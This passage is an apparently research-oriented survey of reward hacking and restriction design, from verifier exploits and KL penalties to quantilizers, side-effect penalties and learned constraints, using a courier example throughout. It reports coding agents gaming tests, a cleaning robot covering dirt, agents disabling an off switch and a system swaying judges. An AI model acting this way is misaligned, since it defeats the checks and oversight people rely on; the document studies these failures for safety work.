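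Hacks also occur when nobody has planted a loophole in the prompts. *Honesty Is a Race* reports that coding agents often exploit the tests when the task is impossible. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied realistic bugs in verifiers, the programs that check mathematics, code and structured commands to software tools. Simple search methods could exploit these bugs to find behaviour that scored well but was mostly incorrect. The paper recommends attacking a verifier with unusual inputs before using it for training.

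Researchers disagree about how much an imperfect verifier matters. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one group of studies in which training tolerated error rates of up to 20%, and another in which it amplified even rare hacks. In its own experiment, the verifier accepts exactly one wrong answer to each of 64 problems, so the error rate stays fixed while the researchers vary how many problems share the same wrong answer. Sharing suppressed hacking in some cases and amplified it in others, so the error rate alone isn't enough to predict how training will affect hacking.

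The kind of error also matters, because a model can exploit a verifier that accepts wrong answers, while rejecting some correct answers wastes effort. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), an over-lenient verifier lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment, and the drop was statistically significant in most. Models exploited a second lenient verifier even more.

It is hard to say which kind of reward is safer. Gao and colleagues measured ordinary reward models, whereas Deng and colleagues planted a loophole, so the complete collapse in their table doesn't show how often a typical verifier would fail this badly. Based on my reading of the mechanism, I would favour verifiable rewards for mathematics, where a final answer is easy to check, and be more cautious about using them for agents that can edit their own tests.

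*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that learned and verifiable rewards share a basic weakness because both reduce many things people care about to one number. A learned reward tends to favour surface features such as length, flattery or a confident tone. A verifiable reward may give a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a sound solution. Designers can supplement a verifiable reward with a learned reward model, or with another language model that checks whether an answer does what the user intended. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that this takes extra memory and computation during training.

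### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Learned and simple objectives both fail under strong optimisation, so the same remedies apply to both. For language models, the usual remedy is the KL penalty in RLHF, which penalises the model for moving away from the starting model. In the courier's case, a fairly strong penalty gives the second row of the table of pressures, and a weaker one gives the rows below it.

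The penalty doesn't make the reward more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. Deng and colleagues' models had a small KL penalty throughout, but three of the four methods in their table still ended at zero. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that a reward model with low error can still produce a bad policy, even with this kind of penalty. The penalty grows with how unusual an action is, not with how harmful it is, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

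A stronger penalty is safer but leaves less room for improvement. If the starting model almost never finds the correct proof, a system that has to stay close to it will rarely find the proof either. Marklund and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, because much of the promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do.

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit optimisation more directly. Cross and colleagues describe them as selecting from the top fraction $q$ of actions instead of always taking the best. In the usual version, the system uses the objective to rank the actions of a base policy, such as a copy of what people do. It then picks at random from the top $q$, weighting each action by how often the base policy would take it.

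No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base policy. For any harm that is never negative, it follows that

$$\text{expected harm} \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm under the base policy}$$

This holds even if the objective is completely wrong about what is harmful. The courier example below uses the same default policy as before.

| Fraction $q$ | Trips over the lawn | Average true cost |
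|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 6.03 min |
| 10% | 1% | 6.17 min |
| 1% | 10% | 7.70 min |
| 0.1% | 100% | 23.00 min |

At 50%, the courier does almost as well as one that knows about the grass. But the guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. If people already cause serious harm on one trip in 1,000, a quantilizer with $q = 10\%$ could cause it on one in 100. The risk also grows quickly if the system makes a separate choice at each step. Ten choices at 10% could make a particular series of actions up to ten billion times as likely, so it is safer to apply the limit to whole plans.

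The same limit also applies to good actions. Suppose a new footbridge offers a harmless 2-minute route that the base policy takes on one trip in 1,000. With $q = 10\%$, the courier would use it on only 1% of trips. Neither a quantilizer nor a KL penalty can distinguish a good new route from a disastrous one if both score highly on the objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep improving outcomes by regularly updating the objective while the system runs, provided the objective always covers the attributes that currently matter most. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must lower an omitted attribute only when doing so helps it achieve its objective. Without that last assumption, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

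Neth objects that a designer who could measure every attribute and how much it matters would hardly need an incomplete objective. He considers a less demanding approach: stop whenever things seem to be getting worse, then try a better objective. This works only if the system lets people switch it off and they notice the harm in time. They may notice too late if, for example, bare patches in a new lawn don't appear until weeks after the courier's first delivery.

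Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to stop the system from changing anything that the objective leaves out. If that were possible, a higher score would always be a real improvement, because everything else would stay as it was. The courier could keep its simple objective, but the restriction would have to cover the new lawn even if no one had thought of the lawn.

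## Can a set of restrictions be complete and binding?

A set of restrictions would have to be complete and binding to protect a lawn that nobody thought of. It is complete if it rules out every harmful act, including unforeseen ones, and binding if the system obeys it even when breaking a rule would earn more reward.

### Penalties and rare violations

A finite penalty isn't always binding. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, shows this with a single decision. (SARC is a proposed framework for controlling AI agents while they run.) A safe action earns nothing. A risky one earns $G$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it breaks a rule and incurs a penalty $M$. The risky action is better on average when

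$$(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon M > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \varepsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}$$

However large $M$ is, the right-hand side stays above zero, so some risks are always small enough to be worth taking.

Suppose the courier would save time by racing along the path but might knock someone over. Here is the smallest penalty, in minutes, that would make the courier walk.

| Chance of an injury | Racing saves 3 minutes | Racing saves 30 minutes |
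|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 297 | 2,970 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,997 | 29,970 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 30 million |

The argument depends on fixing the penalty before choosing the risk. But a designer who knows the largest possible gain and the largest acceptable risk can set a large enough penalty. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) suggests a penalty of $R_{\max}/p$, where $R_{\max}$ is the most the system can earn from its task. The paper describes $p$ as the probability with which the system should respect a right, but the formula makes sense only if $p$ is the largest acceptable chance of a violation. For a gain of 30 minutes and an acceptable risk of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a penalty of 30,000 minutes, close to the figure in the table.

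This doesn't work if the task has no maximum reward. The designer could impose a maximum by shrinking large rewards, but that changes which gambles the system takes. In Bajgar and Horenovsky's example, the owner of an AI system wants as many happy descendants as possible, and prefers a 25% chance of 1,000 to a 50% chance of 100. If the designer scores 1,000 descendants as 99 and 100 descendants as 90, the first gamble has an expected score of about 25 and the second 45, so the system picks the second even though the owner prefers the first.

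Large penalties also make training harder. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a language model that received separate penalties for faults such as repetition and empty responses. Together the penalties outweighed the positive rewards, and the model ended up echoing simple text. The remedy was to cut the penalties by 60–75%, and the paper's rule of thumb is to keep their total below half of a typical positive reward. By Besanson's formula, an agent facing a penalty of $G/2$ would take any risk below two in three, which may be acceptable for repetitive text but not for injuries.

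### Budgets and prohibitions

Besanson's alternative is to count violations separately from the reward and require the expected count to be zero. This forbids the risky action however small $\varepsilon$ is. Taken literally, the rule would also keep the courier indoors, so in practice it has to ignore very small risks, as Barrington's rounding does.

If the budget for violations is above zero, the courier can leave the building, but some violations are accepted. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a controller that adjusts an agent's caution after every action, much as constrained training adjusts the penalty for a violation. With a target violation rate of 1% and a step size of 1, a violation raises caution by 0.99 and each safe trip lowers it by 0.01, so after 99 safe trips the courier is as cautious as it was before the violation.

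Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations won't exceed the target, whatever situations the agent meets, provided the agent can prevent violations by being cautious enough. In their tests, the actual rates closely matched the targets. This seems a good way to limit muddy footprints, but if the method were used to limit injuries, the courier could become less cautious after every safe trip until it hurt someone.

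A prohibition doesn't have this problem, but something has to recognise the forbidden act before it happens. Besanson tested this in 50 runs of a simulated purchasing task. When the tests for forbidden actions were exact, the agent never broke a hard rule. When Besanson added errors to the tests or made enforcement fail occasionally, the number of violations depended on how often these errors or failures occurred, not on how many chances the agent had to break a rule.

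The strength of a restriction also depends on where it is enforced. An instruction in a language model's prompt is weak, because the model can misread or ignore it. A tool that blocks the action is much stronger, and a check outside the agent's software is stronger still. Besanson advises against using another language model as the check, because it would be unpredictable in the same way as the agent. For the courier, the wheel controller could stop it from driving onto any area marked as a flower bed on a map. That would be hard to get around, but if the owner extended the bed without updating the map, the courier would drive over the new part.

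### A robot that hides the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a penalty on a robot with an easy way to cheat. The robot has 40 steps to clean a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry one patch at a time to the bin, or it can put a rug over the dirt. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering dirt earns as much as cleaning it up. The true reward counts only the dirt that reaches the bin.

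A robot trained on the sensor's count covered two patches and delivered none. Osei then trained another with a penalty of 2 for each patch covered and for holding dirt at the end. Each patch that disappears from view raises the count by only 1, so neither covering patches nor holding dirt increases the robot's total reward.

| | Trained on the sensor alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
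| Squares that look clean (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Patches delivered (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |

The penalty was not enough by itself. Covering dirt takes one action, while delivering it takes a long series of moves that the robot would rarely find by chance. Osei therefore recorded 20 episodes of proper cleaning and used them for half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the robot without a penalty. The robot with the penalty also trained for 800 episodes rather than 500, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

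Osei proves that, in this grid, the gain in the sensor's count always equals the number of patches delivered plus the number of penalised acts. For the second robot, the count rose by 3, with 2 patches delivered and 1 penalised act. The robot covered nothing, so the penalised act must have been picking up a patch and never delivering it, although the paper describes the final policy as free of this behaviour.

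A hard cap would be more binding than the penalty. If training allowed at most $K$ penalised acts in an episode, the number of patches delivered could never fall more than $K$ below the gain in the sensor's count. Osei proposed such a cap but didn't test it. With a cap of zero, banning the rug would be easy, but the robot would also have to avoid picking up any dirt it couldn't deliver in time, which requires planning ahead.

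The proof works because Osei designed the grid and knew both ways to cheat. If the robot could also push dirt under the fence, the list of restrictions would be incomplete, because the count would rise with no delivery and no penalty. The study used only one layout, so it's unclear how well the method would work elsewhere.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky has argued that lists of forbidden acts will usually be incomplete in this way. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI system whose objective is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it works out that it could give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. Its next plan uses cocaine. When they penalise every listed drug, it plans to invent a new one. It later plans to build a separate machine to give people heroin, to pay other people to do it, and to advertise the drug.

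The system chose heroin because it scored well, and similar plans are likely to score well for the same reason. Arbital gives three conditions for the problem to recur: the system searches for whatever scores best, there are too many possible plans for anyone to check them all, and the objective doesn't fully capture what people value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition. If we forbid a program to play in the centre, we can check that no other square does the same job.

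People behave like this too, for example when a new law closes one tax loophole and accountants move to the next. A reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an early example from AI. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, the rules changed to block one of its strategies and it found a similar one.

Designers sometimes combine a simple objective with penalties, as Li and Shi did for language-model agents. The argument is therefore still relevant, although another reader objected on the Arbital page that nobody sensible would build a system that maximises one thing and relies on ad hoc penalties to rule out bad ways of doing it.

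Arbital recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. If the owner permits only the path and the road, the courier will stay off the new lawn even though nobody has mentioned it. The courier will also avoid a harmless new footbridge until someone approves it. This matters little for a courier with a few routes, but a software agent has too many useful actions for anyone to approve them one by one.

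### Does every loophole have to be closed?

One reply is that restrictions only have to make the harmful plans worse than a harmless one. Suppose the owner bans stepping in the flower bed, and the courier finds these ways around the ban.

| Way to deliver the parcel | Time | Damages the flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Lay a plank across the bed | 4.5 minutes | yes |
| Pay a passer-by to cut across | 5.5 minutes | yes |
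| Follow the path | 6 minutes | no |
| Drag a ladder over the bed | 7 minutes | yes |

Two more rules, against planks and paid helpers, are enough to make the path the best option. Nobody needs to think of a rule against the ladder, because it is slower than the path. Adding rules can therefore work like fixing bugs, with each rule leaving fewer harmful plans worth choosing.

This is a good reply when a harmless plan is nearly as good as the harmful ones. But if the path closes for repairs, the best harmless route is the 9-minute road, and moving the ladder becomes worthwhile. It would also be worthwhile if a stronger courier could move the ladder in 5 minutes. The list has to cover every harmful plan that is better than the system's best harmless one, and the number of such plans can grow as the system becomes more capable.

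The rules may also all fail for the same reason. If each of ten rules had an independent 50% chance of failing to block a particular harmful plan, the chance that all ten failed would be about one in a thousand. But if the same person wrote all ten without knowing that newts live in the garden, the chance that they all fail to block a plan that harms newts could be close to 100%.

A designer can also reduce how much the system gains from a loophole, for example by rewarding delivery within 10 minutes with no extra credit for arriving sooner. Every route that meets the deadline then scores the same, so the courier has no reason to cross the flower bed or to avoid it. But if crossing gave it a 99% chance of arriving on time and the path only 95%, it would still cross. Limiting the objective therefore works best when something also makes the courier prefer to leave the garden alone.

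### Penalising side effects

Instead of listing what the courier mustn't damage, the designer could penalise it for changing things unnecessarily. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure an action's side effects by how many situations it makes harder to reach. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

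where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If $\gamma$ is 1, this is just the best available chance of ever getting there. The penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline $s'_t$, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\; 0\big)$$

The agent's reward is its task reward minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose each state in the courier example records whether the courier has arrived and whether the flowers and the new lawn are each intact, which makes eight states. With $\gamma = 1$, walking along the path incurs no penalty, because the courier can walk back and can still reach every state. Crossing the flower bed rules out the four states in which the flowers are intact, and crossing the lawn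 rules out the four in which the lawn is intact. If $\beta$ is 10 minutes, the routes have the following scores.

| Route | Time | States lost | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flower bed | 4 | half | 5 | 9 minutes |
| B, path | 6 | none | 0 | 6 minutes |
| C, road | 9 | none | 0 | 9 minutes |
| D, new lawn | 3 | half | 5 | 8 minutes |

The courier takes the path, and nobody had to write a rule about the lawn. The penalty for damaging the lawn is 5 minutes instead of the correct 20, but any penalty above 3 minutes is enough to make the courier take the path.

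Some tasks require irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The penalty applies to breaking the eggs too, so its weight $\beta$ must be low enough for the omelette to be worth making but high enough to stop the agent from knocking over a vase on the way to the kitchen.

### What to compare with

The choice of baseline can create new problems. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, including changes that people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

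Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted can make the agent undo its own work. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues' preferred baseline is, at each step, what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The rescue then counts once, when it happens, and the agent has no reason to reverse it. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase falling some time after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt, the method also predicts what would follow if the agent stopped acting.

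Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. If the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment causes a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but the designer would have to define something similar for every task.

With the step-by-step baseline, relative reachability led to near-optimal behaviour in the sushi and vase simulations, and in a third about pushing a box. However, Krakovna and colleagues set the strength of each penalty by trying several values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences. A designer facing an unknown side effect couldn't do this. The exact method also compares every pair of states. Twenty objects that can each be intact or broken have about a million possible states, which make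 about a trillion pairs.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, avoids this comparison of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra reward functions that have nothing to do with its task. It doesn't try to maximise these, but pays a penalty for changing how well it could:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

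Here $Q_i$ is the best return the agent could get for extra reward $i$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose there are three extra rewards and the agent could earn 10 from each. If an action cuts two of these to 4 and 7, the total change is 9 out of 30, so the penalty is $0.3\lambda$. The penalty is meant to discourage actions like breaking a vase because they interfere with many possible goals, probably including the one the designer forgot to mention.

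Increases count as well as decreases, because an agent that disables its off switch can better pursue almost any goal. Turner and colleagues tested this and other design choices in five small grid worlds.

| Method | Avoids pushing a crate into a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Doesn't undo a rescue | Doesn't block a pallet meant for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
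| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, compared with the start | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, compared with never acting | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, counting only decreases | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The extra rewards were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. But the successful version had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without one disabled the off switch. When the penalty strength $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and left it unable to pursue the extra rewards.

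In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of coloured cells grow and die. The agent had to build grey patterns or remove red cells, and damage to green patterns counted as a side effect. AUP used a single extra reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares AUP with ordinary training.

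| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% of the usual amount |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

An agent penalised for any difference from the starting state caused less damage than AUP on the second and third tasks, but earned less reward. On the last task, where the world changes by itself, it mostly wandered about and earned no reward.

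### Does the designer still have to know what matters?

These results suggest that an agent can avoid some harm without being told what to avoid. But the experimenters still supplied some of the knowledge of what matters. In SafeLife, they counted only damage to green cells. In the courier example, somebody had to include the lawn's condition in the state. If the state recorded only the courier's location, crossing the lawn would make no state unreachable, so it would incur no penalty.

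A record of everything has the opposite problem. The courier would make a detour of up to 5 minutes to avoid a pile of fallen leaves, because disturbing it also makes the exact earlier arrangement unreachable. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) penalises changes to every variable except the ones the agent is supposed to control. It adjusts for each variable's range but otherwise weights them equally, so leaves and flowers would count the same unless a designer changed the weights.

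Some harms hardly affect which states can be reached. If the courier reads a customer's letter and reseals it, the letter, the garden and the parcel are unchanged. The designer could add "nobody has read the letter" to the state, but only after realising that privacy matters.

Two proposals bring back reward inference. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback how much each state should count. Turner and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Rohin Shah and others that uses the state of the world as evidence of what people want. For example, if a room is full of unbroken vases, people have probably been taking care not to break them.

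The same is true of learning from a list of bans. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests that a robot told not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, could learn not to break any vases. More ambitiously, it might learn not to imprison children from rules such as "don't vacuum the cat". A reader pointed out that neural networks often learn simple rules, which helps because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest rule can be the wrong one, such as "do whatever gets the reward button pressed". The post's author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with the post.

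A good general measure of side effects therefore probably requires some knowledge of what people care about. But it may require much less than a full reward function does, since a rough penalty was enough to keep the courier off the lawn. More accurate knowledge would mainly stop the courier from treating leaves like flowers.

### Human rights as a source of restrictions

Bajgar and Horenovsky propose starting from values that many people already agree on. They would base restrictions on negative human rights, such as the rights to life and property, which protect people from interference. Positive rights, such as the right to education, require someone to provide something, and it would make little sense to require every AI system to do that.

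To make these rights precise, they define an action as acceptable if a particular system of courts would judge it so. An AI system would learn to predict the verdict before acting. It would block plans whose risk of a violation exceeds a threshold, and penalise smaller risks in proportion to their size and seriousness. In 2018 the United States had about one road death for every 7,400 registered vehicles, which they offer as a rough guide to the risk people tolerate, though they hope advanced AI systems could do far better.

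This source covers more than a list of specific bans. The right to property would protect the flowers, the new lawn and the customer's parcel without naming any of them, and the right to privacy would protect the letter. Some of the training material already exists. The European Court of Human Rights alone has issued more than 60,000 judgments, and the system could also learn from laws, from direct feedback and, as in Scobee and Sastry's work, from what people avoid doing. But most past cases concern people and governments, and courts may take years to rule on a new kind of harm.

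Most rights also have to be balanced against each other. A court may allow a newspaper to publish private information in one case and forbid it in another. Only a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute. A system that follows human rights would therefore need some of the judgement about trade-offs that restrictions were supposed to avoid. It would need less of this judgement than a system that tried to learn everything people want, and courts already provide a way to settle disagreements.

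Bajgar and Horenovsky recognise that their proposal could have the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem too, because a system that can predict verdicts can also look for harmful plans that a court would allow. They recommend training the system to pursue its task and respect rights together, instead of training it on the task alone and blocking it afterwards. They would also let courts increase a penalty if new harm came to light.

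A harder problem is that the system could get favourable verdicts by influencing the judges. Bajgar and Horenovsky call this one of the main open challenges for their proposal. One idea they discuss is for the system to predict the consequences of each plan and then decide at random whether to carry it out. Judges would rule only on the plans it hadn't carried out, so its actions couldn't affect their rulings. If it did carry out a plan, people could check whether its prediction was accurate. That would work for a courier, whose deliveries can wait, but a system that handles emergencies couldn't leave half its plans undone.

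## What carries over to a new situation, rewards or restrictions?

A restriction that works well at one site may be too strict or too weak at the next. Suppose the courier starts delivering to a new house with no road, where route A across a flower bed takes 4 minutes and route B along the path takes 11. Crossing the bed now saves 7 minutes instead of 2. Here is how the courier would behave with different rewards or restrictions carried over from the original site.

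| What the courier brings | Score of A | Score of B | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, 5 minutes per crossing | −9 | −11 | always crosses |
| Old Lagrange multiplier, 2 minutes per crossing | −6 | −11 | always crosses |
| Budget of 0.1 crossings per trip | −4 | −11 | crosses on 10% of trips |
| Prohibition | forbidden | −11 | never crosses |

Whether the learned reward or the prohibition is right at the new house depends on why the person avoided the flowers. If they were weighing damage against time, they would cross the flowers here, and the prohibition makes every trip worse by the equivalent of 2 minutes. If they were following a rule, perhaps because the flowers belonged to a neighbour, the extra time would not change their choice, and the learned reward leads the courier to break the rule on every trip.

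We can't tell from the original record whether the person trades off damage against time or follows a rule, but we probably could from a few trips at the new house. Someone who trades off damage against time would cross on 80% of trips, because A is 2 minutes better and each minute of difference halves the odds of taking the worse route. Someone who follows a rule but lapses on one trip in ten would cross on 10%. Taking the path three times in a row is about 91 times as probable for someone who follows the rule as for someone who makes the trade-off.

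In some settings, people are clearly making trade-offs. In the Danish car study that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Suppose Danes had kept their old cars because new ones were expensive. A learned restriction against replacing a car early would wrongly predict that they would still keep their old cars after the tax on new ones fell.

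### When a fixed penalty is too small

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of a rule that a penalty fails to preserve. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 but passes through a certain place, while the next shortest avoids it and earns 9. An expert always takes the longer path. Either a ban on the place or any penalty above 1 would explain this. With a penalty of 1.5, the shortest path earns 8.5. In a new environment the longer path earns only 8, so an agent with the penalty takes the shortest path, while an agent with the ban still takes the longer one.

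The survey presents this as a difference in how penalties and constraints generalise. It is a failure only if the expert was following a rule.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert does obey a constraint. They compare two methods that start from a known reward and the expert's policy:

- Constraint inference looks for a cost function that makes the expert's policy the best one within a cap on total cost. A cap of zero makes the constraint a prohibition.
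- Inverse reward correction looks for an amount to add to the known reward so that the expert's policy is the best one without any constraint. This is the kind of simplification that Hugessen and colleagues showed to be equivalent to constraint inference on a single task.

Yue and colleagues first ask how many samples each method needs. For each sample, the learner tries an action in a simulator, observes the next state and learns what the expert would have done. For both methods, the sufficient number of samples is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, and halving the permitted error quadruples it. Apart from other constants, the bound for constraint inference is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. It is larger because constraint inference must also estimate which actions would have earned more than the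 expert's, since the constraint must rule those out. But both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that constraint inference needs more samples.

Reward correction is less reliable in a new environment. In one of the paper's examples, an agent walks up a small grid to a goal worth 10, with a discount factor of 0.7. A forbidden square lies straight ahead, so the expert turns right to go around it. A penalty of 3 on the square is enough to explain the detour. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20, and moves on some squares of the detour go wrong 30% of the time.

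| | Going straight up | Turning right |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment, with the penalty | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| New environment, with the same penalty | 6.8 | 4.0 |

The agent now walks into the forbidden square. Yue and colleagues prove more generally that a transferred penalty fails when the new environment favours the forbidden action by more than the margin the penalty created. In this example, that margin was only 0.5.

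A penalty of 100 would have fitted the expert's behaviour equally well and kept the agent out of the square in both environments. So part of the problem is choosing a penalty that is only just large enough. The demonstrations don't show how much larger it needs to be in a new environment.

With a cap of zero, any positive cost rules out an action, however much reward it would bring. Yue and colleagues prove that learned constraints therefore keep the agent safe in the new environment, but only from actions that were tempting and forbidden in both places. An action is tempting if it would earn more than what the expert did. If the flower bed had been the slow route at the original site, the person would have avoided it anyway, and the courier would have learned no constraint to apply at the new house.

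### How the two methods did in tests

Yue and colleagues tested reward correction and constraint learning on four 49-square grids. In the original grids, the goal was worth 1 and 5% of moves were random. In the new versions, the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15, and 10% of moves were random. Both methods produced safe behaviour in the original grids, though reward correction did so sooner. In the new grids, the corrected reward led the agent into forbidden squares, while the learned constraints kept it out and let it earn about as much as an expert.

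Making the goal up to 15 times as valuable is a severe test of a fixed penalty. But a smaller increase also made the corrected reward unsafe when Yue and colleagues allowed a small total cost instead of none. The corrected reward was safe when the goal was worth 1.4, but not when it was worth 1.6. The learned constraint was safe up to 2, the highest value they tried.

Another test used the half-cheetah, the simulated robot that must not go backwards past a certain line. In the new environment, rewards were 10% higher and the robot's observations were slightly noisy. The corrected reward again failed to prevent violations, and the learned constraint did better. This test used only three random seeds.

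Budgets carry over less reliably than prohibitions. Suppose visiting a square costs 1 and the cap is 0.8. The expert never goes there, which is consistent with any cost above 0.8, so the learned cost could be 0.85. In a new environment, attempts to reach the square fail one time in ten. The average cost of an attempt is then 0.765 according to the learned cost, which is within the cap, but the true average is 0.9.

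### Reusing the penalty as a constraint

These results seem to contradict the claim by Hugessen and colleagues that their simpler method loses nothing in transfer. The two groups disagree mostly about how to use what the method learns. Yue and colleagues keep the learned correction as a fixed part of the reward, while Hugessen and colleagues would take the learned function to the new environment as a constraint and find a new multiplier for it there.

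In the courier example, the learned function gives each crossing a penalty of 5. The person crossed on 10% of trips at the original site, so their average penalty was 0.5 per trip, which can serve as the cap. At the new house, a crossing saves 7 minutes and adds 5 units of penalty, so the penalty weight that enforces the cap is 1.4 minutes per unit, compared with 0.4 at the original site.

| How the courier uses the learned function | Crossings per 100 trips | Average minutes |
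|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 100 | 4.0 |
| Constraint with a cap of 0.5 | 10 | 10.3 |
| Constraint with a cap of zero | 0 | 11.0 |

So a function learned by ordinary IRL can carry over as a restriction, and Yue and colleagues' tests aren't evidence against using it that way. But the designer has to decide whether the person was following a rule, because that determines which row of the table is right.

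Liu and colleagues raise a difficulty with this conversion in their survey. IRL recovers only the product of the cost and the original multiplier. To separate the two, the designer would have to solve the original constrained problem, so the simpler method may not save any work. This seems to matter only if the cap is above zero and comes from somewhere other than the person's behaviour. If the cap is zero, multiplying the cost by a positive number makes no difference. If the cap is the person's average cost, the designer can measure it in the same units, as in the example above. But a legal limit on injuries, for example, would be no use until the designer knew how many units of learned cost an injury represents.

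The conversion also assumes that the learned function contains only penalties. Yue and colleagues' definition of a reward correction allows bonuses too, and it is not obvious how to express a bonus for using the path as a constraint.

### Constraints that include the demonstrator's limits

Liu and colleagues' survey describes the constraint in its path example as independent of how the environment works. That is true of a ban on entering a particular place, but *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned constraint can depend on what the demonstrator was physically able to do.

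For example, the heavily loaded courier needs 3 metres to stop, so a person who never lets it damage the flowers will also never let it head for them at full speed from 2 metres away. The rules "never enter the flower bed" and "never get into a position from which you will enter the flower bed" therefore allow the same trips, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

Control engineers call the set of states from which failure is inevitable a backward reachable tube. It is the set that a shield works out by planning backwards. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference recovers this tube instead of the flower bed itself. The proof compares how often two policies visit each state $s$. One is the expert's, and the other pursues the same reward with no constraint. The best cost function for telling them apart is

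$$\hat c(s) = \ln \frac{\rho_{\text{unconstrained}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where $\rho$ is the frequency of visits. If the unconstrained policy visits a state twice as often as the expert, the cost is about 0.69. If the expert never goes there, the cost is infinite. An expert whose choices include some randomness will sometimes visit every state from which it can still avoid failure, so the cost is infinite throughout the tube and nowhere else. Real experts don't go everywhere, which is one reason to combine demonstrations from many tasks.

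Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle, using about 200 pairs of start and goal. They calculated the true tubes separately. One version of the car could change speed and direction quickly, and its tube was hardly larger than the obstacle. The other was less agile and had a larger tube. In both cases the learned constraint roughly matched the tube. Earlier studies often used agile systems, which may be why people assumed the methods recover the obstacle itself.

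A constraint learned from a heavy courier is therefore too strict for a light one. A light courier that can stop in 1 metre would still avoid positions that it could escape but the heavy one couldn't. In a narrow garden, the constraint could rule out every route.

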